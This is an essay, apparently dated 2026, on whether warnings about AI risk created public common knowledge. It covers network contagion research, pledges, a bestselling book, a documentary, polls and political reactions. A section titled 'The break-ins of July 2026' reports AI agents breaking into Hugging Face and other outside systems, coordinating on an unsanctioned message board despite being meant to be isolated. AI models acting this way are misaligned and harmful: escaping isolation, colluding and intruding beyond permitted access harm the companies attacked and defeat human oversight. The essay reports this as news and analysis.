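If Centola is right, overlapping audiences are less wasteful than they seem. The table also shows how many people hear the warning from at least two of ten creators who each reach 3 percent of the country.

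| How the ten audiences overlap | Hear it at least once | Hear it from two or more |
|---|---|---|
| No shared viewers | 30% | 0% |
| Overlap only by chance | 26% | 3.5% |
| Five pairs, each pair with the same audience | 15% | 15% |
| All ten with the same audience | 3% | 3% |

A campaign meant only to make people aware of the danger should choose creators with separate audiences, but if people need to hear about it twice, the campaign should choose pairs of creators with the same viewers. The second source has to seem independent, though, and viewers who learn that one organization sponsored both creators may count them as one source.

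Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, show that Centola's conclusion depends on the strict assumption that nobody ever acts after hearing from just one source. They imagine people in a circle, each linked to the four nearest, and an idea that people normally adopt only after hearing it from two contacts. It spreads steadily around the circle. When they replace half the links with random ones to people far away, the idea stops spreading under the strict assumption. But if people have even a small chance of adopting it after one contact, it spreads slowly along the circle until enough people hold it for distant strangers to hear it from two of them.

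Random links make the idea spread much faster in a large population. If the population grows 100 times larger, the idea takes about 100 times as long to travel around the original circle, but with random links the longest it should take grows only a little more than tenfold. In a population of a million, the chance of adopting after one contact has to be well above one in a thousand at each step, which is not very demanding. Eckles and colleagues also simulated adding links to hundreds of real social networks, and random long-distance links sped up spread more than links between friends of friends. But they assume that people who adopt an idea mostly keep it. Someone alarmed by one video may lose interest within a week if nobody she knows mentions it.

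This weakens the case for working only through close-knit groups, but hearing a warning from several people probably still helps. Social media can provide some of that. *Complex contagions* (2022), from Centola's group, argues that large networks of peers on sites like Facebook can form "virtual" wide bridges over long distances. A national broadcast can also help, because the next day a viewer may hear about the program from a colleague, a sister and someone at the gas station. This is less likely when a feed shows a video to only one person in each office.

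### Counters, polls and signatures

A view count is the most common substitute for knowing that the country is watching. Anyone who opens the *AI 2027* video can see that it has millions of views, but not whether those viewers live near her or agreed with it. The first 50,000 people to watch saw a much smaller number. In the threshold example, each person can see from a counter that many people watched the video, but not that 59 of her neighbors found it convincing.

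In his 2015 article, Chwe called social media platforms "prime common knowledge generators". He and his colleagues had surveyed 876 participants in the immigration marches of May 2006 in Los Angeles, and only 19 percent had learned of the march online. He thought Facebook and Twitter had since made it much easier for people to see that others knew about a march. His claim is most plausible when friends discuss a post where they can all see it. Someone who sees a clip because software recommended it has little reason to think anyone she knows has seen it.

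Opinion polls measure how many people agree, and they can correct mistaken beliefs about what others think. On climate change, 89 percent of people worldwide want more ambitious government action, but people consistently underestimate how many others share their concern. If people make the same mistake about AI, publishing accurate figures would help. But the poll itself has to become widely known, or the people who see it won't know that others have seen it too. Polls also measure what people think, not whether they would say so in public. And if concern is lower than campaigners hoped, a widely known poll will make that common knowledge.

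Organizers of open letters and pledges can collect names privately and publish them all at once, so nobody has to fear going first. In the example above, they could promise to publish only if at least 41 people sign, so each of the 60 could sign safely. Chwe's 2015 article describes a similar reporting system called Callisto, which lets a survivor of sexual assault record evidence that goes to the authorities only if someone else names the same attacker.

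Pledges can work on a large scale. Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet for about 1,000 years because a girl with unbound feet would struggle to find a husband. Reformers founded societies whose members publicly promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise was essential because it gave the daughters someone to marry. According to the political scientist Gerry Mackie, whose work Farrell's post recounts, the custom collapsed within a generation. An open letter about AI usually asks much less of its signers, and signing it changes little for anyone else.

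Letters about AI also seem to have reached a fairly narrow audience. Trippenbach and colleagues found little strong evidence, as of late 2025, that high-profile warnings had raised public interest in regulating AI. They attribute this to the warnings' focus on extinction, but a list of scientists may also mean more to other scientists and to officials than to the public. A letter can still be useful if it shows each researcher who signs that the others are willing to be named.

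Each public endorsement reveals only one person's view. In mid-2025 Malo Bourgon, a colleague of Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI, described the early response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had believed that many people found the threat of extinction from AI credible but that far fewer would say so publicly. Endorsements from Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, several former national security officials, and others made him think the gap might be smaller. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, wrote that he doubted AI would lead to extinction but still thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

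The title probably made these endorsements more informative. Pinker argues that blunt statements create common knowledge while polite euphemisms don't, because a euphemism lets everyone pretend they understood something else. Readers could interpret praise for a book about "responsible innovation" in many ways, but few could misunderstand what this book's title says it is about.

Endorsements are poor evidence of how many people agree, since publishers print only the favorable replies. Critics made this point when Bourgon published the list. A colleague replied that MIRI had mostly approached people whose views on AI it didn't know, and had received few negative answers, though some people had not answered. This bias matters less for common knowledge. A reader who worries that only cranks believe the warning needs to see a few respectable names, and how many others declined makes little difference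 to her.

Bourgon also reported that many officials and staff in Congress and the executive branch had declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. Some were probably being polite to an author's colleague. If others meant it, they were like the 60 people who had each watched the video alone. Briefing such officials one by one, as ControlAI did with British politicians, can win more private supporters without any of them learning about the others. A public list of supporters helps them learn who else agrees, and so does putting legislators in the same room. The senators who came to Sanders's closed briefing in September 2026 could at least see which colleagues had come too.

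## Whether AI risk had a national media moment in 2025 and 2026

By the time those senators met, people who warn about AI had published a bestselling book and promoted a feature film, and AI agents had broken into real companies' systems. About a week before the briefing, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that drew more than 100 million views within days. Of these events, the post came closest to a national media moment. The book and the film each reached a small share of the country, and news of the break-ins came out in pieces over four months.

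### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The book by Yudkowsky and Soares came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025). Schell's book had peaked at number three. A rank only compares a book with others on sale that week, and MIRI's accounts of the launch give no sales figure. Some buyers also agreed with the book before they read it. In *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!*, MIRI told supporters that preorders and first-week sales count together toward the list, and suggested buying copies as Christmas gifts. MIRI later told them that the book might never have made the list without their support.

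The publicity crossed political lines unusually well. The *New York Times* ran a profile of Yudkowsky, *The Atlantic* published an edited chapter, and Soares went on *War Room*, Steve Bannon's podcast. Yudkowsky and Soares also talked to Ezra Klein, Sam Harris and Hank Green, and their website for the book lists mentions on NPR, ABC News, CNN and the BBC. Whoopi Goldberg and Bannon both endorsed the book. People who follow only *War Room* and people who read only *The Atlantic* could both have come across the argument that fall.

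But each outlet reached a small share of the country, at different times. MIRI says its authors' appearances had millions of views by December. If five million Americans watched at least one, that would be about 1.5 percent of the population, roughly the share that could have seen Carson's excerpts in *The New Yorker*. Carson's argument reached more people because her book remained a bestseller for months and CBS then devoted a program to it.

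MIRI wrote that it was "early to confidently assess the book's impact". It reported that coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. It did not name them, and it was asking for donations on the same page. It also admitted that some journalists had dismissed the book and that producing and promoting it had cost far more than it earned.

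### *The AI Doc*

The nearest thing to a CBS program was *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened in late March 2026. In the film, director Daniel Roher, who is expecting a baby with his wife, asks people across the AI field whether things will be all right. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Far fewer people went to see the film. It took in $646,020 in 786 theaters on its opening weekend and 61 percent less on its second, according to The Numbers' box-office page for *The AI Doc*. The total after two weeks was $1,271,825. MIRI reports that the film sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, which works out to about $14.70 each. At that price, it sold about 44,000 tickets on its opening weekend, or 56 per theater over three days.

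The makers of *The AI Doc* told MIRI that it had earned more in those ten days than the average documentary does in its whole run. It still sold only about one ticket for every 4,000 Americans. *The Day After* reportedly had 1,250 times as many viewers in one night. Most people who encountered *The AI Doc* that spring probably saw only the trailer, which had more than 70 views for every ticket sold.

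As with the book, some of the audience came because campaigners had asked them to. Before the release, MIRI urged its readers to bring their families, host viewing parties or buy out theaters, and offered to consider helping with the cost. This was sensible, since more theaters show a film after a strong opening. But because of this campaign, even 80,000 tickets may overstate how many new people the film reached.

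The film went on sale for home viewing in mid-April and was streaming on Peacock by the end of June. MIRI wrote then that the film "certainly hasn’t reached a critical mass" and asked supporters to post reviews. Streaming may since have brought it a much larger audience, but those people would have watched alone and over many months. The 80,000 Hours video on *AI 2027* had passed 10 million views in the same way.

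### The break-ins of July 2026

The next burst of publicity was unplanned. It followed a security test in July 2026 during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Over the following weeks, it emerged that models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into outside systems. In August, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. CNN reported the Meta case that month. On September 2, PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) explained the subject to a general audience. On November 16, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

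A story that comes out in a series of disclosures can stay in the news much longer than a book launch. In experiments by King and colleagues, online discussion prompted by a set of articles faded within six days. Each new disclosure about the break-ins could start the discussion again, but there was never one day when most of the country was following the story. Television crews also have little to film when software breaks into other software.

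No pollster seems to have asked Americans whether they had heard of the break-ins. The closest evidence concerns Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. In a February 2026 poll for ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 56 percent had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute. But Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found around the same time that 78 percent of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI in general, with similar figures for Democrats and Republicans. The break-ins may have been more noticeable than the dispute, because an AI system hacking a company is easier to explain than a disagreement over a contract.

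Conservative outlets did cover AI's dangers. Malo Bourgon of MIRI discussed Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, in a Fox News segment in the spring. In October, News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reported that 57 percent of Americans viewed AI negatively, citing risks such as hacking and job loss. The San Antonio station carries the conservative hosts Sean Hannity and Glenn Beck. Two examples are too few to establish whether Fox gave the break-ins as much time as CNN did, and "hacking" may have meant criminals using AI rather than agents acting on their own.

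### A resignation on X

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September after only four months there. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Curi reported that the post soon had over 115 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in its first two days.

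Lichtenberg also writes as if more than 100 million accounts had responded to Coxon, but views on X don't reliably show how many people saw a post, as with Nick Shirley's day care video. It is fairer to compare Coxon's post with others on X, and Coxon's had about 19 times as many views as Leike's.

There is better evidence that people heard the news at the same time and knew that others had heard it. By September 9, Axios and Fortune (2026) had covered the resignation, and PBS had carried an Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg found that four earlier warnings by AI insiders had drawn no such bipartisan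 response. Anyone who read about Cruz's remark learned that a prominent Republican had heard the warning and taken it seriously.

AI risk had a national media moment among people who follow politics or technology, but whether it had one among everyone else is unproven. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) said on September 15 that the resignation had propelled AI risk "into the Public Eye", but its editors work on the subject and would have noticed more of the coverage than most people.

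The post also prompted people still at Anthropic to speak publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of its alignment teams, wrote that he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support deliberately pacing AI development. Employees therefore knew that many of their colleagues were worried, which may have made it easier to speak up in September.

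Coxon's seniority doesn't explain the reaction, since Geoffrey Hinton gave much the same warning when he left Google in 2023. Coxon's financial sacrifice may have contributed to it. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports the common criticism that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract rules that favor them. That criticism is harder to make of Coxon, who told Curi that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still has shares in OpenAI.

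Lichtenberg offers two other explanations. One is that voters had turned against data centers and were therefore ready to believe the worst of AI companies. The other is an "availability cascade", a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Small accidents, such as which large account shares a post first, can start a cascade. Lichtenberg points out that true warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of the reaction isn't evidence that Coxon was right or wrong.

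Sharma's resignation shows that these explanations are hard to separate. His post in February 2026, just as opinion was turning against data centers, got about 1 million views. By September the backlash had grown, but AI agents had also broken into several companies, and Coxon cited those incidents as evidence. Luck may also explain some of the difference.

### Polls before and after

If these events alarmed the public, polls should show it. The question pollsters repeated most often in 2026 was whether AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports results from February. YouGov (2026) asked in May, and YouGov (2026) asked again in July. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports the October result from the AP-NORC polling center.

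| Poll | Date in 2026 | Latest event before the poll | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | The book | 63% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | The film | 71% |
| YouGov | July 25–27 | The Hugging Face break-in | 63% |
| AP-NORC | Published October 8 | Coxon's resignation | 64% |

The share in October was almost the same as in February. The rise and fall in between may not be real, because the question wording varied a little and the pollsters sample differently. YouGov draws its respondents from volunteers, while Pew recruits its panel at random. But there is no sign of a jump after the break-ins or the resignation.

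The question of whether AI is moving too fast may be too blunt to detect such a moment. Someone who said "too fast" in February because of her electricity bill could be terrified of extinction by October and still give the same answer. YouGov asked how serious the risks were in a poll on September 18–21, soon after the resignation. Its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called them very serious. That suggests more people had become strongly worried, though mostly outside the Republican Party. In July, 68 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans had agreed that AI was moving too fast, a gap of only 12 points.

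Quinnipiac University pollsters asked that month, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 38 percent of respondents said very concerned and 35 percent somewhat. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, adds these together and concludes that 73 percent of Americans believe there is such a risk, which reads too much into the answers. The pollsters raised the danger themselves, and the words "could potentially" cover even a remote possibility. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand might reasonably say she is somewhat concerned. A single poll also can't show whether concern had risen.

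Pew has the longest series. Since 2021 it has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share who were more concerned went as follows:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
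| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became famous. The June 2025 survey came before both the book and the film, and the June 2026 survey came after both. The two-point rise between the surveys is about the size of the margin of error in Pew Research Center (2026). Neither the book nor the film had a visible effect on this measure, and the 2026 survey ended before the break-ins.

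Pew's question has a middle option, which 37 percent chose in 2026, and its results did not show a change that appeared in other surveys. In March 2026, 55 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Semafor reports that in a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year. Both surveys took place before the break-ins, and Quinnipiac finished days before the film opened, so neither event can explain why Americans were souring on AI by the spring of 2026.

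### Campaigns, incidents or experience

The book could have contributed to the change, since it came out between Quinnipiac's two polls. But people gave pollsters other reasons for worry, mainly jobs and education. In the Gallup survey, almost eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. If the book had driven the change, more people should have been talking about losing control of AI.

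Direct experience is a more promising explanation, because most people had used AI by early 2026. In Annenberg's survey, 22 percent of Americans had used it almost every day in the past month and 16 percent had not used it at all. But people who use AI tend to fear it less. Anthropic reports that 54 percent of people who use it at work every day worry about job loss, compared with 70 percent of people who don't use it. Suppose everyone belongs to one of these two groups, and the share of daily users rises from 30 to 50 percent. If using AI reassured people, the share worried about job loss would fall from about 65 to 62 percent.

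People who like AI may be more willing to use it, in which case wider use wouldn't change attitudes. Either way, greater use doesn't explain why attitudes got worse, and disappointment with the products doesn't seem to either. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 21 percent of Americans trusted AI's answers most or almost all of the time, largely unchanged from a year earlier, while the share expecting harm rose by 11 points.

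People can also feel AI's effects without using it. A graduate who can't find a first job may blame AI, and so may a homeowner whose electricity bill has gone up. Gallup (2026) found that views had worsened most among young adults, even though many of them use AI. Opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026, at about the time of Quinnipiac's poll, and by September 77 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity rates. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year, according to a count cited by Lichtenberg. Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, governors from opposite parties who had welcomed the industry, moved to restrict it that summer.

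Everyday grievances therefore explain why opinion soured in early 2026 better than the campaigns or the break-ins. The break-ins and Coxon's post may explain the stronger worry that YouGov found in September, since both were recent and concerned control of AI systems. The campaigns' influence is easier to see among politicians. Representative Sherman cited the book when he announced his bill, and Sanders made his video with the book's authors before any of the break-ins.

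### From concern to votes

None of these polls measures salience, because people can say AI worries them without ranking it against prices or health care. When the Seismic Foundation made people choose among themes within AI, existential risk came last. People have to choose among all issues when they answer the most-important-problem question that Edy and Meirick studied and, more or less, when they vote in an election.

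Dislike of AI was widespread, but so far few people have done much about the extinction risk in particular. On March 21, 2026, a week before *The AI Doc* opened, campaigners marched through San Francisco, where many AI companies are based, to ask the companies to agree to a pause. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The same article cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their net opinion of the immigration agency ICE.

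AI was a newly prominent issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that they blamed on data centers. These themes are close to those that did best in the Seismic Foundation's test. A voter could have heard a lot about AI that fall without hearing a candidate mention human extinction.

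Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and a national swing that large usually has more to do with the president and the economy. Transformer also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring AI safety did well, which reverses the impression left by the primaries, when nearly all the candidates backed by Leading the Future won. But this result may not reflect voters' views on AI, because a group that backed more Democrats would have done well in 2026 whatever its position on AI.

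### What officials did

Officials had begun to act before the break-ins. The Future of Life Institute reported in newsletters earlier in the year that Trump had endorsed an AI "kill switch" and signed an executive order on AI, and that Illinois had passed what the institute considers the strongest AI safety bill in the country. New models, lobbying and public anger over data centers could all have contributed to these actions.

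The pace increased after Coxon's resignation. Sanders and Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence on September 23. The Center for AI Safety's newsletters report that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI by September 29, and that six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House by October 13. Preparations for the dialogue probably started before the resignation, since governments rarely arrange talks with China in three weeks, although the timing suggests a connection. California's lawsuit has the clearest cause, because it is about the Hugging Face attack itself. The state would have had that case even if nobody had read the book, seen the film or followed Coxon on X.

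Voters' general unease may matter more to legislators than any of these events. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda in 2027, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, even though few people voted on the issue. Trump would still have to sign it.
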